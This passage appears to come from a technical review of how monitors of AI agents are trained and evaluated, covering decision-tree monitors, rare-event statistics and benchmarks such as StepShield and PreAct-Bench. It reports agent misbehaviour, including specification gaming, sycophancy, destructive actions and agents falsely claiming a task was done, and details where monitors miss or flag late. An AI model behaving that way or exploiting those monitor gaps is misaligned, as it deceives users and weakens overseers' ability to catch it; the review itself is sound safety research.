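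An engineer who reads only the top of a deep tree won't fully understand the monitor. In Snake, the top three levels leave out most of the questions about obstacles, so they don't explain why the full tree lets some turns pass. However, a single flag is much easier to understand than the whole tree. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, but a reviewer who wants to know why it flagged one action needs to read at most ten questions.

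Explanations based on trees can also be unstable, because small changes in the data may produce a completely different tree, according to scikit-learn's documentation. An engineer could check for this by growing several trees from different samples of the pairs and seeing whether the same questions appear near the top.

Carmel and Katz judged readability themselves. They planned a double-blind trial of how people interpret the trees, which would give much stronger evidence about whether a particular depth is readable.

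### Comparison with VIPER

VIPER, a method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree to imitate an agent's whole policy, because a tree is easier to verify mathematically than a neural network. For the traffic lights, VIPER's tree had 3,139 nodes (questions and leaves together), while Carmel and Katz's had 511. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions, so these trees had 1,570 and 256 leaves. For Snake, the sizes were much closer, with 241 nodes in VIPER's tree and 211 in Carmel and Katz's.

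Carmel and Katz found their own trees easier to interpret than VIPER's, but this doesn't show that VIPER makes unnecessarily large trees. VIPER's tree must choose the right action in every state, while theirs only has to recognise one kind of mistake. VIPER's traffic-light tree also used the 80 raw flags, without a grammar.

Carmel and Katz also compared how well the resulting agents behaved over 100 runs. For the traffic lights, the agent retrained with their method misbehaved less than VIPER's tree, which misbehaved less than the original agent. VIPER's tree earned about the same reward as the retrained agent, or slightly more, which doesn't match their conclusion that their method earned higher rewards than VIPER in both case studies. In Snake, all three earned similar rewards, and the retrained agent misbehaved least.

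### How far the results can be trusted

Retraining reduced undesirable behaviour by amounts ranging from about 60% for Aurora to 93% for Snake, so the trees were accurate enough to be useful in training. These results don't establish how deep the trees needed to be, because Carmel and Katz varied the size of the penalty, not the depth of the tree. A tree of depth 3 might have reduced misbehaviour in Snake almost as much. It might also have penalised the snake for turning to avoid walls, which would be harmful in a game where dying carries a penalty of 100 points.

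A short tree would also become less precise as retraining made bad actions rarer. Suppose 16% of the snake's actions are bad at first, as in the training data, and retraining reduces this by 93%, to about 1.1%. If each tree has the same error rate on bad and harmless actions, the precision of the tree of depth 3 would fall from 0.78 to 0.17, so most of its penalties would be for harmless actions. The full tree's precision would fall only from nearly 1 to 0.94.

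The reported accuracies may be too optimistic, because the preprint doesn't make clear whether they come from pairs the trees had not seen in training. For Snake, even a separate test set might not show much about how the trees handle new pairs. The apple can be in eight positions relative to the snake, nearby obstacles can form 16 combinations, and the snake has four directions and four actions. This gives at most 2,048 different state-action pairs, but the training data contain about 21,500, so many must be repeats. If the developers set some pairs aside at random for testing, most of those would probably also appear in the training data.

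The difference between the two Snake trees is far too large to be due to chance, but the full tree's precision is uncertain. If its accuracy was measured on all 21,500 pairs and the error rate was the same in both classes, it made only about 14 false alarms and three misses. If the pairs are also independent, the uncertainty in the false-alarm count alone means that precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.96. A smaller test set would give a wider range.

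The task was also unusually easy for a tree. The labels came from written rules, and the grammars could express most of the conditions in those rules. A deep enough tree can reproduce such a rule almost perfectly. Labels for language-model agents are often less consistent, because human reviewers disagree about where an agent went wrong. Past a certain depth, a tree trained on such labels would start to learn the reviewers' mistakes. More depth also wouldn't help if the grammar couldn't express an important fact, such as whether the user had asked for a deletion.

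Finally, retraining changes which states the agent encounters. Safe RL Team's *viper verifiable reinforcement learning* describes this problem for trees that imitate agents. Even a tree that predicts actions accurately in the training data will probably reach unfamiliar states once it acts for itself. DAgger, the algorithm VIPER builds on, therefore lets the tree act and uses the original agent to label each state the tree reaches with the correct action. It then adds these examples to the training data and grows the tree again.

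Developers could update a monitor in much the same way, by labelling new pairs from the retrained agent and growing a new tree. This would take little work for Aurora, the traffic lights and Snake, where a written rule can label any number of pairs. It would take much more if people had to label the pairs, particularly after successful retraining. If the share of bad pairs fell from 16% to 1.1%, reviewers would have to read about 90 pairs to find each bad one, instead of about six.

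## What does a shortage of bad examples do to training and to measurement?

Carmel and Katz had between 3,500 and 14,000 bad examples for each of their trees. If only 200 of an operator's 100,000 labelled sessions are bad, the operator has to use those 200 for both training and testing a monitor. An even split leaves 100 for training and 100 for measuring how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. With so few examples, the monitor can easily learn coincidences instead of real patterns, and the operator may not be able to tell from the test whether the monitor is good or mediocre.

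### Small leaves and overfitting

A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so even if the operator trains it on all 200 bad sessions, each leaf holds on average fewer than 0.2 of them, next to about 97 harmless ones. A greedy algorithm does better than this average because it chooses questions that group bad sessions together. But it keeps splitting after it has captured the real patterns, and the last questions isolate single bad sessions by whatever sets them apart, such as an unusual file name. A new session with the same file name is probably harmless. The tree is then overfitting, which means it fits accidents of the training data. As depth increases, its training accuracy keeps rising while its accuracy on new cases levels off or falls.

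The leaves of a decision tree that few training cases reach cause most of its errors. Researchers call them small disjuncts, because a tree is equivalent to a list of rules joined by "or", one for each leaf. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, measured their effect on 30 datasets. Following Holte and colleagues, he defined a leaf's size as the number of training cases it classifies correctly. On one dataset of 435 cases, 45 of the tree's 50 leaves had a size below 10. Leaves of size 0 to 4 produced 5% of the tree's correct answers on new cases and 73% of its errors. The largest leaf, which covered 23% of the training cases, made no errors.

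The pattern was strongest where the tree was accurate overall. For each dataset, Weiss took the smallest leaves that together gave 10% of the correct answers. In the ten datasets with an error rate below 12%, these leaves caused between 47% and 85% of the errors. In the dataset with the highest error rate (46%), they caused only 10%. A monitor of rare behaviour resembles the accurate trees. Large leaves can correctly classify most of the 99,800 harmless sessions, so overall accuracy is high. But any leaf that flags by majority vote must be small, because there are only 200 bad sessions.

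### A depth curve for card fraud

The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook, shows how tree depth affects the detection of a similarly rare event in the *Real-world data* section on model selection. The trees learned from one week of real card payments and then scored the payments of a later week. About 0.25% of the payments were fraudulent. The last column below shows what share of the 100 cards the tree ranked most suspicious each day were actually compromised.

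| Depth | Average precision, training week | Average precision, later week | AUROC, later week | Precision in daily top 100, later week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.626 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.755 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.812 | 0.196 |
| 7 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.826 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.020 | 0.838 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.018 | 0.831 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.758 | 0.008 | 0.520 | 0.014 |
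| 50 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.545 | 0.017 |

On the training week, average precision rose with tree depth, and at depth 50 the tree ranked every fraud above every honest payment. On the later week, average precision peaked at depth 6 and had fallen by more than half at depth 8, although AUROC was still rising. At depth 50, average precision was about what random scores would achieve. Small leaves probably explain the difference. A leaf with one fraud and no honest payments gets the highest possible score, so as depth grows, the top of the ranking fills with payments from leaves that contained only fraud in training by chance. These leaves contain too few payments to affect AUROC much, but average precision depends mainly on the top of the ranking.

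A developer who chose the tree depth by AUROC would have picked 8. Investigators would then have found just over a third as many compromised cards in the daily top 100 as at depth 6.

Averaging many decision trees makes overfitting less harmful, because the chance patterns that each tree learns partly cancel out. A random forest does this with trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data. When the Fraud Detection Handbook repeated its tests over several periods, a forest of 100 trees of depth 10 had an average precision of 0.080, compared with 0.068 for a single tree of depth 6. But the single tree, which people can read, did just as well among the 100 top-ranked cases each day, with a precision of 0.232 against 0.227 for the forest.

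### Class weights

Each leaf of a decision tree takes the majority label of its training sessions, so at a prevalence of 0.2% most leaves label every session harmless. A common correction is to give bad sessions more weight. To give the two classes equal total weight, each bad session must count as much as 499 harmless ones. The tree then flags a leaf with 1 bad session and 399 harmless ones, because 499 is more than 399. On the training data, this catches one bad session and raises 399 false alarms. Balanced accuracy still rises slightly, because it uses the same weights.

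One bad session in 400 is also weak evidence that the leaf is unusual, because 400 sessions picked at random have a 55% chance of including at least one.

This problem gets worse as the tree gets deeper. A tree with useless questions and 1,024 leaves would scatter the sessions at random, about 98 to a leaf. With a weight of 499 on each bad session, it would flag every leaf that contains one, which is about 18% of leaves. On the training data, it would catch all 200 bad sessions and flag 18% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.91. On new sessions, it would flag 18% of both classes, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

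Weights change both the labels on leaves and the questions the algorithm chooses. An operator can change the labels without retraining by flagging every leaf whose share of bad sessions exceeds a lower threshold. Weighting raises that share in every leaf but never changes the order of the leaves, so it has no effect on AUROC or average precision on a finished tree. It can improve or worsen the ranking only by changing which questions the algorithm chooses during training.

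### Resampling

Developers can also change the training data by undersampling, which discards common cases at random, or oversampling, which repeats rare ones. Hoens and Chawla (2013), in *Imbalanced Datasets*, warn that undersampling throws away useful information and oversampling can cause drastic overfitting.

Both problems are severe at a prevalence of 0.2%. To get equal classes by undersampling, a developer would have to discard all but 200 of the 99,800 harmless sessions. If 50 of the harmless sessions were one kind of hard negative, such as deletions the user had asked for, the expected number left would be 0.1, so the tree would probably be trained without any. Oversampling would put 499 copies of each bad session into the data, and a leaf containing one accident would look like a leaf with 499 consistent examples.

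SMOTE, a method that Chawla helped to develop, creates new rare cases instead of copying existing ones. It picks a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours, then places a new case on the line between them. This is plausible for quantities such as payment amounts, but less so for agent sessions, because a point halfway between a session in which the agent deleted a database and one in which it leaked a password may not describe any possible session.

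The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* section on imbalanced learning compares these corrections on trees of depth 6. For each metric, it uses the correction strength that did best on earlier payments.

| Correction | AUROC | Average precision | Precision in daily top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.869 (depth 7) | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| Class weights | 0.881 | 0.066 | 0.183 |
| Undersampling | 0.892 | 0.066 | 0.201 |
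| SMOTE | 0.882 | 0.056 | 0.168 |
| SMOTE and undersampling | 0.883 | 0.045 | 0.119 |

Every correction raised AUROC and lowered the two metrics that depend on the top of the ranking, average precision and top-100 precision. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between test periods, but random forests showed the same trend more clearly. As the share of fraudulent payments in their training data rose from about 1% to 50%, average precision fell steadily from 0.093 to 0.069 and top-100 precision from 0.254 to 0.177, while AUROC stayed between 0.919 and 0.926.

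Rebalancing seems to help the tree find frauds that look fairly ordinary, but it also puts more honest payments near the top of the ranking. An operator whose reviewers only have time for the highest-scoring sessions should probably rebalance mildly or not at all.

### Pruning and smoothing

Pruning removes splits that don't appear to help on new cases, which gets rid of many small leaves. In Weiss's measurements on the dataset of 435 cases, pruning reduced the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%, and the remaining errors were less concentrated in small leaves.

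Pruning a decision tree based on how many errors each split corrects can remove the most useful splits in a monitor of rare behaviour. Suppose a split isolates 1,098 sessions, of which 100 are bad. Those sessions are about 45 times as likely to be bad as the average session. But harmless sessions are the majority on both sides of the split, so the tree flags nothing with or without it. Because the split corrects no errors, pruning removes it.

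Hoens and Chawla therefore recommend growing the full tree and smoothing the scores of its leaves. They cite experiments in which this worked better than any other configuration. Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with b bad sessions among n gets the score

(b + 1) / (n + 2).

A leaf whose only session is bad then scores 0.67 instead of 1, so it ranks below a leaf with 20 bad sessions out of 20, which has more evidence and scores 0.95.

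Laplace smoothing has a flaw when bad behaviour is rare, because it pulls every score towards 50%. A leaf with eight harmless sessions and no bad ones scores 0.10, while a leaf where 20 of 400 sessions are bad scores only 0.05. Adding m imaginary cases in the same proportion as the real classes avoids the problem:

(b + mπ) / (n + m).

With m = 100 and a prevalence of 0.2%, the leaf without bad sessions scores 0.002 and the leaf with 20 scores 0.04.

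### Splits that ignore prevalence

The usual measure for choosing questions also depends on prevalence. If "yes" counts as a flag, the share of Gini impurity that a question removes is equal to the square of its Matthews coefficient. Hellinger distance is an alternative that uses only the shares of bad and harmless sessions that answer "yes", here written as TPR and FPR:

d = √[ (√TPR − √FPR)² + (√(1 − TPR) − √(1 − FPR))² ].

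The two measures can prefer different questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad sessions that answer "yes" | 50% | 90% |
| Harmless sessions that answer "yes" | 1% | 20% |
| Gini impurity removed at 50% prevalence | 32% | 49% |
| Gini impurity removed at 0.2% prevalence | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Hellinger distance at any prevalence | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Gini impurity favours question B when the classes are equal in size and question A when bad sessions are rare. Hellinger distance favours B in both cases. When bad sessions are rare, 9% of the sessions with a "yes" to A are bad, compared with 0.9% for B. But A puts half the bad sessions in the very large "no" group, while B keeps 90% of them in the "yes" group, where later questions can remove the harmless sessions. B is therefore a good first question for a deep tree with plenty of data, and A is better if it is the tree's last question.

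According to Hoens and Chawla, Hellinger trees reduce the need for resampling, and ensembles of classifiers insensitive to class sizes often do better than carefully tuned resampling. Chawla helped develop both Hellinger trees and SMOTE, so results from other researchers would be stronger evidence.

### Trees that maximise balanced accuracy directly

A solver can choose all of a decision tree's questions and labels together, instead of picking one question at a time. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2021) introduced FlowOCT, which treats each training case as one unit of flow. The unit enters at the top of the tree, follows the answers down to a leaf, and leaves through an exit for the class that the leaf predicts. Counting the bad cases at each exit gives the true positives and misses, and counting the harmless ones gives the other two cells of the confusion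 matrix.

The solver can then maximise balanced accuracy or the lower of recall and specificity, require a minimum precision, or find the highest recall with specificity above a set floor. For rare behaviour, a specificity floor such as 99.9% is probably the most useful option, because operators can calculate it from the number of false alarms they can handle. The guarantee covers only the training data, though.

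Tu, Fan and Wu (2024) developed *BooleanOCT*, a similar method in which one question can combine several features, such as whether at least two of five conditions hold. They trained BooleanOCT and FlowOCT to maximise balanced accuracy on nine datasets. On new cases, BooleanOCT averaged 0.791 and FlowOCT averaged 0.711. BooleanOCT was better on eight datasets and equal on one. In a separate comparison, which weighted errors based on the ratio of the two classes, BooleanOCT had lower weighted error than a class-weighted greedy tree on all nine datasets.

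Much of BooleanOCT's lead over FlowOCT comes from one dataset, Ionosphere, where 25 of 351 cases belong to the rarer class. BooleanOCT's balanced accuracy there was 1.000 and FlowOCT's was 0.637. But when Tu and colleagues trained FlowOCT for plain accuracy, it classified every Ionosphere test case correctly, which would also give a balanced accuracy of 1. Its low score may therefore mean the solver ran out of time. Without Ionosphere, BooleanOCT averages 0.765 and FlowOCT 0.720.

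Optimising the right metric can't make up for having too few examples. An appendicitis dataset had 530 features but only 106 cases, 21 of them in the rarer class, and half the cases were used for training. On new cases, FlowOCT had a balanced accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance, and BooleanOCT had 0.524.

These methods also slow down as trees get deeper, because the problem roughly doubles in size with each level. On most datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 cases, Tu and colleagues found that FlowOCT could not find the best tree beyond depth 2 within 15 minutes. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, report that many exact methods still struggle beyond depth 5 on large datasets. Their approximate method reached depth 8 on datasets of up to 60 million cases, and on medium and large datasets its accuracy was on average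 3.66% higher than that of greedy trees. But it minimises the unweighted number of errors, so when only 0.2% of sessions are bad, it would need class weights to keep it from favouring trees that hardly ever flag.

### What 20 bad sessions can show

The same shortage affects the test. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 10,000 sessions, of which 20 are bad, and it catches 18 of them. Its measured recall is 0.90. The simplest 95% interval, 0.90 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.77 to an impossible 1.03. The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1. For a measured rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

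[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for the monitor's recall runs from 0.70 to 0.97, so the monitor may miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of bad sessions. If it had caught 180 of 200 bad sessions, the interval would be 0.85 to 0.93.

A perfect result on harmless sessions can also be misleading. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − FPR)ⁿ = 0.05. After 1,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, the rate could still be 0.3%. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.90, that would mean a precision of 0.23. To show that precision is at least 0.90 at a prevalence of 0.2%, the developer would need about 15,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, even if recall were known to be 0.90.

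Brodersen and colleagues' method combines the uncertainty about both error rates. It starts by treating every value of recall and specificity as equally likely, then updates these beliefs with the test results. The updated beliefs follow beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 that become narrower as the counts grow:

recall ~ Beta(TP + 1, FN + 1)

specificity ~ Beta(TN + 1, FP + 1).

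A computer can get the distribution of balanced accuracy by drawing a value from each curve, averaging the two, and repeating this many thousands of times. If a classifier catches 18 of 20 bad sessions and raises 200 false alarms among 9,980 harmless sessions, its measured balanced accuracy is 0.94. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.84 to 0.97. This range extends further below 0.94 than above it because recall can't exceed 1.

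### Choosing a depth without choosing noise

A simpler formula gives the standard error of balanced accuracy, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and harmless test sessions:

½ √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

The standard error for this test is about 0.03. Almost all of it comes from the 20 bad sessions, whose term under the square root is more than 2,000 times as large as the term for the harmless ones, so testing on more harmless sessions would make practically no difference. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the developer would need about 225 bad sessions. At a prevalence of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read more than 110,000 randomly chosen sessions to find that many.

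Catching one more of the 20 bad sessions raises balanced accuracy by 0.025. If a tree of depth 6 catches 18 and a tree of depth 8 catches 19, the difference could easily be luck. Testing both trees on the same sessions helps, because only the sessions on which they disagree affect the comparison. Even then, if one tree catches everything the other does and more, it must catch at least six more, a difference of 0.15 in balanced accuracy, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard sign test.

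Comparing many tree depths also makes the best one's test score likely to be too high. If ten trees were equally good and their test errors were independent, the best measured balanced accuracy would be about 0.05 too high on average. The real overestimate is smaller, because trees tested on the same sessions tend to make similar mistakes.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* shows how this can mislead a developer even with several hundred frauds a week. On simulated payments, a tree of depth 50 had the highest AUROC in the validation week, at 0.820. In the test week it scored 0.788, while a tree of depth 6 scored 0.817. For depths 3 to 7, average precision in the validation week was between 0.532 and 0.538, so there was almost no reason to prefer one depth, but in the test week it ranged from 0.542 to 0.588.

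Similarly, on the real payments, counting each fraud twice gave a slightly higher top-100 precision than equal class weights in the earlier data (0.218 compared with 0.214), but a lower one in the test periods (0.183 compared with 0.232).

One remedy is to repeat the validation on several earlier periods and see how much the results vary. A common rule is then to choose the smallest tree whose score is within one standard error of the best. This rule works poorly with balanced accuracy when bad sessions are rare. On 9,980 harmless sessions, a tree with 10 false alarms is clearly better than one with 200, but the difference changes balanced accuracy by less than 0.01, well within the standard error. Comparing recall and the false-positive rate separately makes more sense, because the test measures the false-positive rate far more precisely.

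### Choosing which sessions to label

Reviewers can find bad sessions faster by reading more of the sessions that the classifier scores highly. The labelled sample then over-represents those sessions, but reweighting corrects for this by counting each session picked with probability s as 1/s sessions.

The three-score monitor from the comparison of AUROC and AUPRC is a useful example here too. Reviewers have time to label 2,000 of its 100,000 sessions, which they divide as follows.

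| Score | Sessions | Labelled | Each counts as | Bad sessions expected in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 240 | 240 | 1 | 140 |
| Medium | 1,936 | 880 | 2.2 | 18 |
| Low | 97,824 | 880 | 111 | 0.2 |

They can expect to find about 158 bad sessions, compared with about four in a random sample of 2,000. This gives a good estimate of precision and many more training examples.

Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the 20 bad sessions among the 97,824 with low scores. If the monitor flags high and medium scores, its true recall is 0.90. But reviewers have an 84% chance of finding none of the 20, and they would then estimate recall as 1.00. If they find one, it counts as 111 bad sessions, and their estimate drops to about 0.62. Even if they review 880 low-scoring sessions and find no bad ones, the rule of three still allows for about 330 in the whole group, which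 would mean a recall of only 0.35.

The extra training examples are also mostly kinds the monitor already recognises. To find other kinds, reviewers need sessions from a different source, such as user complaints or a second monitor that works differently. If they read only flagged sessions, they can't estimate recall.

### Sessions from the same task

The intervals so far assume independent sessions, but agents often run the same task many times, and a monitor that misses one bad session in a task will probably miss others like it. Suppose the 20 bad test sessions come from four tasks, five from each, and the correlation between the monitor's results within a task is 0.5. The variance of recall is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the usual formula gives. The 20 sessions provide about as much information as seven independent ones, and the standard error of balanced accuracy rises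 from 0.03 to almost 0.06.

Developers can account for the similarity between sessions from the same task by resampling whole tasks. They draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the sessions of each task they draw, and recalculate the metric. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual sessions instead would make the interval too narrow. They also need to keep each task's sessions together when they divide data between training and testing. Otherwise, a tree-based classifier can score well by recognising the task.

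Resampling by task is unreliable when there are few tasks. Resampling four tasks with replacement can produce only 35 different combinations, and none of them will include a kind of misbehaviour that is missing from the original four.

### When wrong labels outnumber bad sessions

At a prevalence of 0.2%, wrong "bad" labels outnumber correct ones once reviewers mislabel more than about 0.2% of harmless sessions. Suppose 200 of 100,000 sessions are bad, and reviewers label all 200 correctly but mislabel 0.5% of the harmless ones. They then mark 699 sessions as bad, 499 of them wrongly. A perfect monitor would flag only the 200 bad sessions, so its measured recall would be 200 / 699, or 0.29, and its measured balanced accuracy would be 0.64.

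Mislabelled sessions also harm training. A deep tree will make a small leaf for a harmless session labelled as bad, just as it would for a rare kind of misbehaviour. Class weights make the error worse, because the tree then flags every similar session.

A second review of the 699 sessions marked bad takes little work. If the second reviewer also mislabels 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently of the first, only two or three of the 499 wrong labels will remain. In practice more will remain, because the sessions the first reviewer mislabelled are often hard negatives that the second will mislabel too.

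The second review doesn't find bad sessions that the first reviewer marked as harmless. If a monitor correctly flags one of these, the flag counts as a false alarm. Suppose reviewers missed 20 of the 200 bad sessions, and a monitor catches 88% of all bad sessions without ever flagging a harmless one. The test would show about 18 false alarms and a precision of 0.90 instead of 1. Reviewers could recheck every session where the monitor and the label disagree, but this favours the monitor, because the mistakes it shares with the reviewers stay uncorrected.

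## How are monitors of running agents scored today?

Bad sessions are scarce, so researchers who test monitors usually create their own, and their test sets probably contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request. Felicia and colleagues built similar pairs for coding agents in StepShield. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour from the steps before it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't.

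| Evaluation | What the monitor judges | Share of bad cases | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A complete answer or trajectory | 50% | Miss rate, false-alarm rate |
| Felicia and colleagues | Each step in turn, up to the first flag | 50% in the main test | Recall, false-positive rate, timeliness |
| *PreAct-Bench* | The steps before the first openly unethical one | 50% | F1, miss rate, precision at an assumed 8% |
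| Advani | A whole conversation | About 7% for simple classifiers, 45% for LLM judges | AUROC, recall at a fixed share of flags |

### Misses and false alarms on paired cases

Yang and colleagues tested 22 LLMs as monitors and reported miss rates and false-alarm rates separately. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%.

Models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed few cases but raised more false alarms, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged a harmless response. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an inherent tension between safety and usefulness. Some of the pattern may instead reflect how readily each model flags, because models that separate the two classes equally well but use different thresholds would also show a negative correlation. Many models also did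 worse than another model on both rates, so fewer false alarms don't always come with more misses.

A monitor's instructions also affect its errors. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each flag, the monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations but flagged many more harmless responses. The requirement did little to help them detect sycophancy, which they often missed with or without it.

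Average scores can hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. A version trained on sycophantic answers missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but only because it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. A version trained on all 153,581 examples missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model.

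### How early the flag comes

StepShield's main test uses 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones. The monitor sees each step before the agent carries it out, and only its first flag in a run counts. Felicia and colleagues compared an LLM judge, a guard that searches for 847 text patterns linked to security problems, and a hybrid of the two.

They measure timeliness with the Early Intervention Rate. If r is the first bad step in a run, then

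Early Intervention Rate = bad runs first flagged between step r and step r + 3 / bad runs flagged at any step.

This rate leaves out the bad runs that a monitor never flags. A monitor that flagged one bad run in time and missed the other 107 would score 100%. The last column shows the share of all bad runs that the monitor flags in time, which is the rate multiplied by recall.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Early Intervention Rate | Bad runs flagged in time |
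|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| Pattern-based guard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The pattern-based guard flagged 93 of the 108 bad runs, but only about 21 of them within the window. On average, its first flag came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. These early flags were false alarms when they were raised, but they count as successes in recall because the run later turned bad. Flagging every run at a random step would give an Early Intervention Rate of 24%, about the same as the guard's.

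The hybrid does badly because the pattern-based guard runs first and can flag a step on its own, passing only uncertain steps to the LLM. In Claude Code, by contrast, a second stage re-examines everything the first stage flags, so it can remove the first stage's false alarms.

A window of three steps is also too long for irreversible actions. If the agent deletes a database at step r, a flag at step r + 1 comes too late, but the Early Intervention Rate counts it as early. On a larger StepShield set of 639 bad and 639 clean runs, 59% of the judge's detections came within three steps of the misbehaviour, and 34% came within one step.

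The comparison of false alarms also reverses on the larger set, where the judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the pattern-based guard flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that these runs were unusually easy for the guard because they came from the same templates used to develop its patterns. They also consider the runs unusually hard for the judge, though the reason is less clear. The judge's recall fell too, to 62%.

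### Precision at an assumed prevalence

Felicia and colleagues also calculate what precision would be if 8.1% of runs were bad. Applying Bayes' theorem to their error rates gives the precision at lower prevalences.

| Prevalence | LLM judge | Pattern-based guard |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.1% | 0.60 | 0.089 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 0.2% | 0.033 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.0011 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the judge would raise about 59 false alarms for each bad run it caught. The guard's precision is barely above the prevalence in every row, so a run it flags is only slightly more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

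Even the judge's precision of 0.60 is uncertain. Its false-positive rate of 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. Precision at 8.1% prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.77. With the error rates from the larger set, precision would be only 0.13.

Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% share of bad runs by including 639 in their collection of 7,935 runs. They call this share conservative because other benchmarks report much higher failure rates, including 62.5% to 82.2% for AgentHarm. But AgentHarm gives agents harmful requests, so its results don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

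*PreAct-Bench* uses a similar figure, 8%, which is roughly the share of malicious user queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but uses it as the closest available proxy. The true rate for agents could be much lower because models can refuse malicious requests, although agents can also misbehave when the request is harmless. The close match with StepShield's 8.1% is a coincidence and doesn't make either figure more credible.

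At a prevalence of 8%, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, giving it a precision of 1.00, but missed 31% of the bad trajectories. Even if it had judged 1,000 harmless trajectories without a mistake, its false-positive rate could still be up to 0.3% by the rule of three, and its precision at a prevalence of 0.2% could then be as low as 0.32. Qwen3-30B's precision of 0.89 at 8% would fall to about 0.16 at 0.2%. None of the seven models in this comparison met the study's targets of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%.

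*PreAct-Bench*'s main metric, F1, gives a very different ranking. When half the cases are bad, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. Two of the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, averaged exactly that and ranked well above GPT-oss-120b, which scored 0.455. Yet at a prevalence of 8%, GPT-oss-120b had a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.08 for flagging everything. It missed 62% of bad trajectories, so it isn't a good monitor, but its flags would be worth reading.

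### Is a larger monitor a better one?

Felicia and colleagues ran their judge on the main test with three LLMs. The last column below shows what 100,000 sessions of 13 steps each would cost at their prices.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 0.1% prevalence | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 5.6% | 0.95 | 0.017 | $390 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.94 | 0.089 | $520 |
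| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 0.94 | 0.016 | $19,500 |

As a monitor, Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and was no better at separating bad runs from clean ones. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest balanced accuracy, but if one run in 1,000 were bad, o4-mini's precision would be about five times as high. This difference could be luck, because it depends on o4-mini raising one false alarm and GPT-4.1-mini raising six.

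In *PreAct-Bench*, larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. Average F1 was 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, 0.73 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for Qwen3-30B. But GPT-oss-120b scored slightly lower than GPT-oss-20b.

Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. *PreAct-Bench* reports that reasoning makes monitors worse. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.63 and raised the miss rate from 32% to 45%, but it also raised precision at 8% prevalence from 0.45 to 0.83. An operator with little time for reviewing might well prefer the reasoning version. For Qwen3-30B, reasoning nearly doubled the miss rate without improving precision. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B missed far fewer cases than the ordinary version.

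Advani compared LLM judges with a much simpler method. His main data come from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what the customer asked. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of the failed runs, they falsely claimed success, for example by announcing a refund they had never issued.

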